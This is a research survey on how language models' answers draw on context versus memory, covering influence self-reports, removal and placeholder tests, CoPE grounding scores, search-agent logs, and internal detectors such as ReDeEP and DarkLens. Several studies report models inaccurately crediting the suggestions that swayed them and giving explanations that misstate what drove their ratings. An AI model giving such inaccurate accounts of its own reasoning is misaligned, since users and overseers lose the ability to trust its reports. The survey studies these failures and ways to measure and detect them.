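Zhou and colleagues score the final statements by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a model credits information that was influential and how often it refrains from crediting information that wasn't. A model that always or never credits its sources scores 0.50. On trivia questions that included a user's suggestion, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so its crediting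 a suggestion was weak evidence that the suggestion had been influential. GPT-5.5 scored highest, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

They then used a method called CREDIT to train four open models to do better. It keeps the reasoning and answer from the model's own responses and replaces only the final line with one that matches the measured label. The training data covers user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 across the four models, and from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. A control model trained on the same lines in shuffled order stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the labels rather than practice with the format.

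A simple rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, does nearly as well overall. It scores 0.76–0.89 because a model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. But users can already see whether the answer agrees with the suggestion. It is harder to tell whether an answer that agrees with the suggestion depends on it. CREDIT did this better than chance for every model and question set, though confusing agreement with dependence was still its most common error. Across several types of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong in 339 of 2,121 scored responses, or about one in six.

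Zhou and colleagues trained a model to admit an influence in its reasoning, but this didn't carry over to the final statement that the user reads. The model scored 0.74 on its reasoning and 0.50 on its final statement. Transfer between types of information was also limited. Training on all four types partly improved statements about types the model hadn't seen, such as a user's claim to expertise, but training on user suggestions alone made statements about the other types worse. This would be expected if the model learns which situations tend to change its answers, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it observes its own workings.

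Their definition suits a user who wants to know whether a model independently agrees with a suggestion, but it fits retrieved documents less well. If a passage confirms what the model already knew, the correct statement under this definition is "none", even though a reader would want the citation to check the answer. Two passages that agree would also be a problem, because removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as influential. This problem didn't arise in Zhou and colleagues' tests because they used either a single piece of information or several that conflicted.

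### Removal tests on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for the answer. A tester can remove parts of it, as with a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also apply AT2 to the reasoning, treating each sentence as a source and scoring its influence on a statement in the final response. Prefix leakage matters here too, because a tester who removes a document but keeps the reasoning it shaped will underestimate the document's influence.

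In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) delete one word that comes before a given point in a model's reasoning and check whether the most likely next word at that point changes. If it does, and the word the model actually wrote was the most likely one either before or after the deletion, they call the deleted word a *pivot word*. They then mark the pivot word in the text and ask the same model whether deleting it would change the next word.

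The models often answered no. Across three benchmarks, the two Qwen models failed to recognise 31.3–79.7% of the pivot words, and the two Gemma models failed to recognise 10.7–46.4%. Jiang and colleagues also tested words in the original prompt, counting a word as influential if removing it changed the average log-probability of the whole response by at least 0.1 nats per token. The models failed to recognise between 9.1% and 68.0% of these words.

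These figures need more caution than those from Zhou and colleagues because they cover only words that did have an influence, so a model that answered yes about every word would get a perfect score. Gemma's lower rates could mean that it identifies its influences better, or just that it answers yes more often.

Some of the influences are also slight. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which made "significant" the most likely word at 12.1%, though neither word was ever very likely. For the prompt words, Jiang and colleagues asked whether removing the word would change the claims or numbers in the response, but they measured the probability of its exact wording. A change of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a response of 200 tokens, but the model might still reach the same conclusion in different words, and then the right answer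 to their question would be "no".

GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1 and human annotators judged some of the same words and largely agreed with the models' verdicts. In a separate check, people judged 87% of a sample of 150 unrecognised pivot words superfluous to the reasoning. So the models seem to have judged whether a word *looks* relevant, as any reader could, rather than reporting what influenced them. If so, asking a model whether it used a document may mostly reveal whether the document looks useful for the answer.

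### Placeholders

Deleting "and" from a sentence also probably makes it ungrammatical, and the model may be responding to the bad grammar. Replacing the removed part with a neutral placeholder can cause a similar problem. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, encountered this when they tested models that rate from 1 to 5 how morally acceptable an action is in the situation an image shows. In one scenario, a person accepts an opened bottle of water from a stranger. That sounds risky without the image, which shows someone visibly overheated and a concerned older adult in a public place.

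Each model explained its rating, and GPT-4o judged whether the explanation treated the image, the text or both as necessary for that rating. Park and colleagues then replaced the image with a plain grey patch, or the description of the action with generic text, and asked for a new rating. The rating changed by at least one point in only 31–44% of cases where the explanation relied on the image, compared with 49–66% where it relied on the text. They conclude that explanations can make the image seem important while the rating depends more on the text.

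They also warn that a grey patch or generic text can shift a model's behaviour because such input is rare in training. They therefore treat the results as a measure of sensitivity to a standard change, not as proof of what the model relied on. This caution applies especially to the comparison between image and text. Replacing the description leaves the model no action to judge, which alone may change its rating, whereas a grey patch still leaves an action to rate.

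The rate was highest, at 64–79%, for explanations that relied on both the image and the text. But Park and colleagues counted these cases as changed if *either* replacement moved the rating, so each case had two chances to change. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 34.5% for image explanations and 63.1% for text explanations. Two independent chances at those rates would produce a change 76% of the time, close to the 78.8% they observed. Runs with an irrelevant photograph, and repeat runs with nothing changed, would help show how much of these rates is due to the missing content.

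## Where the statements in ordinary answers come from

Deleting part of a prompt or replacing it with a placeholder can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the prompt intact and splitting the model's ordinary answer into statements. They check each statement against the context and attribute the unsupported ones to parametric memory. This requires only the context and the answer, so it works with any commercial model. But the check measures only whether the context supports a statement, so establishing where the statement came from takes further argument.

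### Matching single facts

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called WikiAtomic in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o split 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each state one fact, and kept 50 sentences per article. A manual check of 1,000 sentences found 12 that still combined several facts or had changed the meaning. The researchers then gave nine models between 2 and 50 sentences from an article and asked them to describe the topic with this information. They split each response in the same way, and an entailment model scored every sentence from 0 to 1 for how strongly the context implied it. Sentences that scored above 0.5 counted as contextual, and the rest as parametric.

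In the paper's example, the context describes the Boeing 717 as a jet airliner and a twinjet, with two engines and two columns of seats. GPT-4o repeats all this and adds that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. Nothing in the context implies that number, so the sentence counts as parametric.

Averaged over the nine models, the contextual share was 56% with 10 sentences of context and 67% with 30 or more. With 50 sentences, the share ranged from 49% for Phi-3, a small model, to 72% for Claude 3 Opus and two others.

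The contextual share can rise with the length of the context even for a model that ignores the context, so the rise from 56% to 67% may not reflect growing reliance on it. Suppose a model recites the same ten facts about the Boeing 717 every time. If a context of 10 sentences contained two of them and a context of 50 sentences contained six, the contextual share would rise from 20% to 60%. A tester could correct for this by scoring the answer from a no-context run against the same sentences. Tao and colleagues did something close to this for five topics and found that the no-context answers were very similar to the 50-sentence contexts. This confirmed that context and memory agreed, as they had intended, but it also means that the models could have written many of the "contextual" sentences without the context.

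The context did change the answers. Models wrote the most with no context, and they wrote far fewer parametric sentences when given four sentences of context. Four sentences can't support much of a long answer, so most of that drop must have come from the models writing less. Instructing the models to use only the context removed nearly all the parametric sentences on a sample of 20 topics.

### CoPE and the neglect of later sentences

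The following year, Tao and colleagues developed the procedure into a framework called CoPE, which they also used for the false-sentence test described earlier. They added 100 articles in Spanish and 100 in Danish and tested six models. Two, o3 and Qwen 3 235B, are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

CoPE has two measures. For an answer with sentences $S_1,\dots,S_n$ and a context $C$, the contextual knowledge score is

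$$\mathrm{CK}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[C\text{ entails }S_i]$$

and the parametric share is whatever remains of 100. To calculate recall, they divide the context into segments. For segment $Q_q$, which has $|Q_q|$ sentences,

$$\mathrm{CR}_q=\frac{1}{|Q_q|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[Q_q\text{ entails }S_i]$$

An answer that repeats one sentence from a 50-sentence context has a CK score of 100 but a recall of only 2% over the whole context.

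In English, CK levelled off at around 70–75 for most models and about 55 for the reasoning models. Scores were generally lower in Danish. In the published version, they range from around 50 to 76 percent across models and languages.

Tao and colleagues checked the scoring on artificial answers made of ten sentences from the context and five about unrelated topics. The correct score was 66.7, and CoPE's average was within a tenth of a point of 66.9 in all three languages. This is an easy test, because a sentence about an unrelated topic is much easier to reject than a true statement about the same aircraft that is missing from the context.

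They also found that answers with a higher CK score contained fewer factual errors, and concluded that grounding reduces hallucination. Some of this correlation is built into the method, because they checked facts against Wikipedia, which is also where the context came from. A sentence that matches a true context is therefore almost certain to pass.

Models drew most on the first quarter of the context and least on the last, and the gap widened as the context grew. Tao and colleagues call this "lost-in-the-later". It appeared with only 50 short sentences, far less text than these models can accept. Encyclopedia articles tend to begin with the most important facts, but that can't be the main cause, because recall from each part of the context changed by only about 5% when Tao and colleagues shuffled the sentences for 450 questions.

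"Lost" is a little strong, because the models could evidently use the later sentences, even though they didn't by default. Recall became much more uniform when the prompt told the model to use only the context and to draw on all of it fairly. A request to describe a topic also doesn't require every fact, and the 2024 study found that answers tend to follow the order of the context, so a model that stops early leaves out whatever came last.

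Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before answering, substantially lowered recall but not CK. For Llama 3.2 90B in English, CK rose from 70.5 with the ordinary request to 73.1 and 75.1 with two chain-of-thought prompts, so the context supported slightly more of each answer. The answers were often less than half as long, which left room for fewer facts, so the lower recall doesn't show that the reasoning drew the model away from the context. The prompts also asked for the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, and a fact that the model used only in its reasoning could be missing from the answer. The reasoning models' lower CK scores are a different result, because the context supported less of what those models wrote.

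### What a match leaves open

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the earlier one about Berlin. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document contains that fact or only a statement that snow melted slowly on the hills. Matching would classify only the first answer as contextual, but the model may have recalled "Paris" both times.

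The CoPE study also tested models with false contexts. As in other substitution tests, a false statement in the answer almost certainly came from the context. In English, GPT-4o's CK score was nearly as high with false sentences as with true ones, but in Danish it fell from 68.2 to 53.3. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 76.3 to 65.0 in English and from 72.7 to 48.8 in Danish. Most of the matched sentences in English could therefore have come from the context, though this rests on 20 topics and assumes that models treat true and false contexts alike.

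The parametric group is also mixed. If a context says that a factory opened in 1990 and closed in 2010, an answer might say that the factory operated for two decades. This follows from the context, but an entailment model could easily miss the arithmetic and classify the statement as memory. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the parametric share may include generalisations and new inferences as well as remembered facts.

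Tao and colleagues' results suggest that generalisations, misreadings and sentences that the matching wrongly rejected make up a fair part of the text that the input doesn't support. They applied CoPE to summaries of 232 meetings, and with an ordinary prompt the transcripts supported 83.2% of what Llama 3.2 90B wrote. A model is unlikely to have memorized what people said in a particular meeting, so most of the other 17% probably falls into these categories. Because unsupported text can have several sources, the reasoning models' low scores are also hard to interpret. Tao and colleagues suggest that long, step-by-step answers drift from the input, but these models may also draw more valid inferences from it.

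Better matching wouldn't fully solve either problem, because two identical sentences can have different origins. Researchers need other evidence, such as the removal tests above or the model's internal activity. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains classifiers on that activity. For search agents, researchers can also use the agent's log.

### Whether search agents find answers or verify them

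A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, opens web pages and decides when it has enough information to answer. The log records the model's reasoning and search results in order, so a tester can see where a name first appeared.

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns such logs into graphs of which searches contributed to later queries and to the final answer. It splits the answer into units such as names, dates and numbers, and uses a language model to trace each unit to the searches that support it. It attributes units that no search supports to prior knowledge. Measured against 100 graphs annotated by people, the links had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean that none were missing or spurious. Agents that relied less on prior knowledge were more often correct, though some correct answers included remembered facts that the agent had never checked. The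 method still attributes a fact to a search if the agent already knew the fact and merely looked it up.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines that case. It starts with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, and the average for six models was 26.1%. The researchers then let the models search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the answers. The average fell to 6.2%.

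The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The result also shows that what they retrieved, or failed to retrieve, had a large effect on their answers. An agent that relied on its memory could have kept its answer when the search found no support, but these agents usually did not. An agent can therefore start with a remembered answer and still depend on the page that confirms it. Some of the remaining documents were misleading, which probably made the agents even less likely to keep their answers. The prompts also differed, since the closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation.

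The logs give more direct evidence. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% later in the search. When a search returned a supporting document, the four models measured used its evidence within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time. Here too, the model could have inferred the information that first appears in its reasoning from earlier pages instead of remembering it.

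To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days, and left out widely reported events. The answer itself may be older. For example, one question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and uses its severity score as a clue to an older flaw in an email marketing tool. The answer is the year of the older flaw, 2020.

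All eleven models scored below 2% on the new questions without tools. With search, they scored 28.0–43.2%, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh in the ranking, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. People who could search the web solved 30% of a sample from BrowseComp and 31% of one from the new set, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in general.

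Losing the help of memory is a plausible reason for the drop, but the paper's figures give little support to its further suggestion that the models memory had helped most also lost the most. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many BrowseComp questions as Kimi-K2.5 (44.5% against 19.7%), yet their scores with search fell by similar amounts, 32 and 30 points. The agents also all used the same search service. If it covers recent, obscure pages poorly, every score would fall, however much the model had relied on memory.

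### Web addresses from memory

An agent can also remember where to look. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) recorded where nine models got the address of each web page they tried to open while answering 220 investment research questions. They attributed an address to search if its domain, such as sec.gov, had already appeared in the log, and to memory if it hadn't.

For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of the addresses came from memory. The share was roughly half that for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. It was below 5% for the other models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had none in 1,093 attempts. The models used addresses from memory to go directly to well-known sources of financial data, such as the US regulator's website.

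Addresses from memory led to access errors significantly more often than addresses from search. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to addresses the model had invented and to sites that blocked automated visitors. Only the invented addresses are failures of memory, because a model can correctly recall the address of a real page and still be blocked from opening it.

The 26.7% figure probably understates how often Claude Fable 5 supplied an address itself, because the method checks only the domain. If a search returns one page from sec.gov and the model then writes the address of another from memory, the method counts both as search results. The origin of an address is also weak evidence of the origin of the answer. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the nine models in this comparison, and a revenue figure it takes from a filing is equally well grounded whether it remembered the filing's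 address or found it by searching.

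## Measurements inside the model

When a fact is in both the document and the model's memory, researchers can't tell which source the model used by comparing the answer with the document or by removing the document. If the model is open, they can record the numbers the network computes while producing the answer and look for traces of each source. They can also change those numbers and see how this affects the answer.

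The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that a few dozen layers update in turn. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*. In each layer, *attention heads* add information from earlier tokens, including those of the document, and a *feed-forward layer* then processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the next-token probabilities.

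A document can affect an answer only through attention, because a feed-forward layer has no access to other tokens. There is also evidence that feed-forward layers store much of what a model learned in training. But a feed-forward layer receives a vector that already contains information from the attention heads, so its output may be a response to the document. An attention head can also pass on a fact that an earlier layer retrieved from memory. Several measures nevertheless equate attention with context and feed-forward layers with memory.

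### Source and target in translation

An early version of the problem appeared in machine translation, where a system chooses each word based on the source sentence and the words it has already written. If it relies too heavily on its own words, it may write something fluent but unrelated to the source. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) used *layer-wise relevance propagation* to measure how much the source and the earlier words each contribute to a prediction.

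The method takes the score of the most likely next word and treats it as a total of 1. It then works backward through the layers, dividing the relevance of each unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.6, and three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2 to its value. They receive 0.45, 0.15 and nothing. The total never changes, so when the calculation reaches the input tokens,

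$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{target})=1$$

where $R_t(\text{source})$ is the summed relevance of the source tokens for the $t$-th word of the translation, and $R_t(\text{target})$ is that of the words already written.

A source share of 0.7 means that the source gets 70% of the credit for a prediction. It doesn't mean that the word's probability would fall by 70% without the source, so it doesn't measure dependence in the sense used so far. The share also leaves out evidence against the word. Voita and colleagues tried giving negative contributions equal weight but rejected this on rather informal grounds, because the resulting heatmaps didn't look reasonable.

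In their English-French systems, the source share fell as the translation grew. They suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words matter, while fluency needs more attention. Prefix leakage also lowers the share, because the method credits an earlier French word to the target side even if that word came from the source. When they replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence, the source share dropped sharply, even after one unrelated token. Source shares were higher in systems trained on more data and in one trained to improve whole translations instead of single next words. Wang and Sennrich (2020) had linked the latter kind of training to fewer hallucinations, so a low source share looked like a promising warning sign.

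The expected drop in source share during hallucination did not appear in translations that a system had produced by itself. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations by misspelling source words, capitalising them or inserting a random token at the start. One misspelled sentence about Republicans Abroad became a Chinese notice about administrators' right to delete comments. They collected 2,200 hallucinations and compared each with the good translation of the original sentence. The source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations.

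Hallucinations differed from sound translations in where the relevance fell in the source. The important source words change as a sound translation proceeds, but in hallucinations the same few words, mostly near the beginning, kept their relevance from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues measured this "staticity" as the similarity between the source contributions at neighbouring stretches of the translation. It was more than two standard deviations higher in the hallucinations, including the fluent ones.

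They then trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on disturbed sentences and tested it on 831 natural translations that bilingual annotators had labelled. Its AUC was 0.965 for English to Chinese and 0.914 for German to English. Without the staticity features, the AUC fell to 0.800 and 0.766. Replacing relevance with plain attention weights lowered it to 0.686 and 0.701.

In these failures, large parts of the output had nothing to do with the source, so the detector may not catch a smaller error such as a single wrong date. Staticity probably won't work for question answering, because a good answer may depend on the same sentence throughout. The finding about the source share is more general, and it is consistent with the earlier cases of answers that depended on their context without being supported by it.

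### The two scores of ReDeEP

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate context from memory in retrieval-augmented generation. It gives each attention head an *external context score* and each feed-forward layer a *parametric knowledge score*.

The context score starts with the attention that a head gives to the document while the model processes an answer token. It keeps the tenth of the document's tokens with the most attention, averages their vectors from the last layer, and compares this average with the answer token's own last-layer vector:

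$$\mathcal{E}_n^{\ell,h}=\cos\Bigl(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}}x_j^{L},\;x_n^{L}\Bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of attended tokens for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $x_n^L$ is the last-layer vector of answer token $n$, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The score is high when the answer resembles what the head attended to.

The knowledge score compares the residual stream just before a feed-forward layer, $x_n^{\mathrm{mid},\ell}$, with the stream just after it, $x_n^{\ell}$. A technique called the logit lens converts each of these into next-token probabilities $q$, as if the network ended there. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

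$$\mathcal{P}_n^{\ell}=\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(q(x_n^{\mathrm{mid},\ell}),\,q(x_n^{\ell})\bigr)$$

A response's score is the average over its tokens. In Llama-2-7B's answers from RAGTruth, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores when annotators found no hallucination. The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores in answers with hallucinations. The heads whose scores tracked the annotators' labels tended to be *copying heads*, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to, although the correlation was only 0.41 to 0.46. Sun and colleagues therefore subtract the context scores of selected heads from the knowledge scores of selected layers, with fitted weights, and treat a high result as a warning of hallucination.

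The table compares the AUC of the better of the method's two versions with that of the best other method tested. One version works token by token and the other works on larger chunks. Dolly is a second dataset, whose documents are accurate.

| Model | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | Best other, RAGTruth | ReDeEP, Dolly | Best other, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
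| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The scores predict hallucination labels moderately well, but it is less clear whether they measure what their names suggest. If a model recalls "Berlin" from memory while one of its heads attends to "Berlin" in the document, the context score should be high. The score is therefore closer to a measure of whether the document supports the answer than of whether the model used the document. This is even clearer for the chunk version, which compares the answer with the most-attended chunk using a separate embedding model that turns texts into vectors reflecting their meaning. Almost every head showed the same difference, but all the heads' scores share the answer token's last-layer vector, so they are not 1,024 independent observations.

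The knowledge score has a different problem, which is that it measures how much a feed-forward layer changed the prediction but not the direction of the change. In the Eiffel Tower example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities was 0.30. A layer that shifted the model from "Rome", the answer in the passage, to "Paris", the answer it remembers, would score 0.30. A layer that shifted it from "Paris" to "Rome" would get the same score, because the divergence is the same in both directions. Calling the change parametric knowledge is an assumption, and one of the paper's own results fits the name poorly. The knowledge scores were lower when the model knew the right answer than when it hallucinated without knowing it. Sun and colleagues do describe both scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

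### InterpDetect and DarkLens

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed both scores with Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, on questions about companies' financial reports. They trained a classifier on the scores from every head and layer, because the link with copying heads that Sun and colleagues had found in Llama did not appear in Qwen. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 74.7 out of 100 on Qwen's own answers. On answers by GPT-4.1 mini, it was 75.4, close to the 76.9 that GPT-5 scored as a judge.

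In the second result, the method caught 94% of the hallucinations, and 63% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. The reported figures imply that at most half of those test answers counted as hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of no more than about 67. The labels came from an automatic detector and two language-model judges, not from people. Tan and colleagues dropped answers on which neither judge agreed with the detector, which probably removed many of the harder cases.

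The paper argues that any model's internal signals can show how far an answer relies on its context. But when Qwen scores GPT-4.1 mini's answers, Qwen's feed-forward layers can't show what GPT-4.1 mini remembered. The classifier did equally well on both models' answers, which suggests that it mainly compares the answer with the document.

Two other papers keep ReDeEP's general plan but change the measurements. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) adds semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies among possible answers. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) keeps the knowledge score but replaces the context score with one that doesn't need attention weights.

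Their idea starts from the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. Changes to the vector along some directions barely affect any token's score. Kuleshova and colleagues use the 5% of directions with the least effect, which researchers call the *dark space*. For a vector $h$, with $P_{\mathrm{dark}}h$ for the part of it that lies in this space, the *dark matter ratio* is

$$\mathrm{DMR}(h)=\frac{\lVert P_{\mathrm{dark}}h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

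A vector of length 10 whose dark part has length 2 has a ratio of 0.2. A higher ratio is supposed to indicate more use of the context. The detector, DarkLens, subtracts it from the knowledge score, and both come from a single run of the model. (For detection, the number of directions and the layer are settings chosen on a small validation set.)

The next table gives the range of AUCs across models. MaxProb is a simple baseline that uses the probability of the generated answer.

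| Data | Models | DarkLens | ReDeEP | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 3 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.63–0.72 | 0.67–0.75 |
| RAGTruth, news summaries | 3 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.51–0.61 |
| XSum, one-sentence summaries | 6 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.53–0.63 |

DarkLens beat ReDeEP in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between test splits. Adding the knowledge score to the dark matter ratio made little difference for most of the models that Kuleshova and colleagues checked. The choice of directions mattered more, since the AUC fell close to 0.5 when they used the same number of directions from elsewhere in the space.

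ReDeEP scores much lower here than in its own paper. Differences in implementation may explain some of the gap, and so may the earlier tests' pooling of three kinds of task from RAGTruth. Hallucination rates in RAGTruth range from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks, so a detector scores higher on the pooled data if it recognises the type of task, even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones within a task.

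### Reading another model's answer

A detector can also work without the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a second model, the observer, which receives the context, the question and the finished answer but generates no text. The researchers average the observer's vectors over the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle of the network. A *probe*, here a logistic regression, then estimates from this average whether the answer contains anything unsupported.

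Probes trained on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth answers were tested on 2,700 others. Their AUC was 0.879 when they used the internal states of a 3-billion-parameter observer model and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the observers directly whether any part of an answer was unsupported gave an AUC of only 0.418 to 0.728. Evidently the observers' internal states contained information that their replies to this question didn't.

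The size of that gap is uncertain, because Rathmayr and colleagues used a single untuned prompt and describe their direct-question results as lower bounds. MiniCheck scored 0.663 on whole answers in their test, compared with 0.831 on single sentences in Bouke's. Asking about one sentence at a time might have helped the observers too.

Some of the probes' success comes from easier distinctions. Averaging the separate results for the three tasks, instead of pooling the answers, lowers the best probe's AUC from 0.894 to 0.859. Answer length alone gives an AUC of 0.664 overall and 0.712 for questions. The figure for questions is close to the DarkLens results on questions, although the DarkLens tests treated each author model separately. Length explains little of the best probe's score, which was still 0.881 when only answers of similar length were compared.

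The probes seem to depend little on which model wrote the answer. Leaving one of the six models out of training changed the AUC by no more than about 0.02 on average. The probes depend more on the kind of data. Without further training, they scored 0.837–0.943 on questions from HaluEval, another benchmark, but 0.643–0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth's training and test answers share one set of annotation rules, so part of what a probe learned may be those rules.

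In detecting unsupported text in Llama-2-13B's answers, a probe in a model that had no part in writing them reached 0.916, compared with the 0.824 that Sun and colleagues reported for ReDeEP, which uses Llama's own internal states. This is a strong result, although the comparison is not quite fair because the probe had many labelled answers to learn from. The other model has no access to where Llama got its facts, so ReDeEP's success in predicting the labels is weak evidence that its scores measure Llama's use of context. The same applies to other detectors judged mainly by their labels, such as the one in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), which separates internal states into simpler features.

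### From correlation to cause

Researchers have to interfere with an internal component to find out whether it influences an answer. Sun and colleagues added noise to the attention of the copying heads, and separately amplified the feed-forward layers whose knowledge scores correlated with hallucination. Both changes affected the probability of good responses significantly more than the same changes to other heads and layers.

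This shows that the components matter for writing those responses, but it is weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations, because a component can be necessary for good answers without causing the errors in bad ones. In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers during generation whenever a token's hallucination score was high. The responses then contained somewhat fewer hallucinations, as judged by GPT-4o. This is evidence that the combination plays a causal role, though the change could also have made the answers more cautious or closer to the document's wording.

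A more precise technique is *activation patching*. A tester runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the answer follows. Take the two passages about the Eiffel Tower. With the passage that names Paris, the probability of "Paris" is 0.98. With the one that names Rome, it is 0.25. The tester copies the vector at one layer and position from the Paris run into the Rome run, and suppose the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.80. The share of the difference that the copied state restores is

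$$\frac{0.80-0.25}{0.98-0.25}\approx 0.75$$

The input text was the same before and after the patch, so the copied state must have caused the change. The tester can repeat this at every layer and position to map where the decisive information travels. The method has a version of the placeholder problem, because a vector copied from one run may fit badly with the other activations in the run that receives it. A careful test therefore needs a control patch that disturbs the model equally but carries different information.

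Kuleshova and colleagues include such a control in a test of the dark space. They gave models a sequence of 64 random tokens, repeated once. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. They then swapped only the dark parts of the vectors between sequences, four neighbouring layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, this cut copying accuracy by up to 95%. Swapping other directions, chosen to do the same damage to ordinary text prediction, left copying largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B.

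They next tried passages that contradict what the models learned, including a set made by entity substitution. This time they shuffled the dark parts among positions within the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model assigned the target answer a higher probability than the alternative. The target is the passage's answer in the two conflict tests and the true answer in three tests of recall without a passage.

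| Model | Test | Unchanged | Control shuffle | Dark shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap (conflict) | 88 | 81 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA (conflict) | 98 | 99 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 95–100 | 80–83 | 93–99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap (conflict) | 83 | 87 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConflictQA (conflict) | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 95–100 | 95–100 | 94–100 |

In Qwen, the dark shuffle damaged the use of context and spared recall, while the control shuffle did almost the reverse. This is good evidence that context use and recall rely on partly separate parts of the vector. It isn't conclusive, because the recall tests were short yes-or-no questions, and shuffling positions may do more harm in a prompt that contains a whole passage.

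The 22% in the first row doesn't show that the model turned to its memory instead. Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible answer that was neither in the passage nor the remembered one, and its probability rose almost exactly as much as that of the remembered answer. The model had moved away from the passage's answer without returning to its own. A fall in context use therefore doesn't by itself mean a rise in memory use, although a detector that subtracts one score from the other may lead readers to assume it does.

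Enlarging the dark part, instead of shuffling it, made the models prefer the passage's answer more often, and shrinking it made them prefer that answer less often. In Llama, the benefit peaked at a small increase and then declined. These experiments support the dark matter ratio as a measure of context use better than its AUC does, but they tested deliberate changes to the vector rather than the differences that occur between ordinary answers.

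### When the passage and memory agree

Patching can also help when the document and the model's memory both supply the answer. *Causal mediation analysis* compares the total effect of a change in the input with the part that passes through a particular internal state. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge...* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) applied it to factual questions in the Llama and Phi families. When a model recalls a fact, information normally flows from the tokens that name the subject of the question to the end of the prompt. When the prompt included a retrieved passage, those tokens contributed little and most of the information came from the passage. Tan and colleagues summarise the finding as a "shortcut" bias towards retrieved text.

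If that is right, models often take an answer from the passage even when they could have given it from memory. A no-context run would therefore underestimate how often the model used the passage. But a form of the repeated-evidence problem also applies here. If the passage is enough to produce the answer, disturbing the route from memory will have little effect even if that route was active. So the analysis shows that the model could answer without its memory, but it doesn't rule out that memory contributed.

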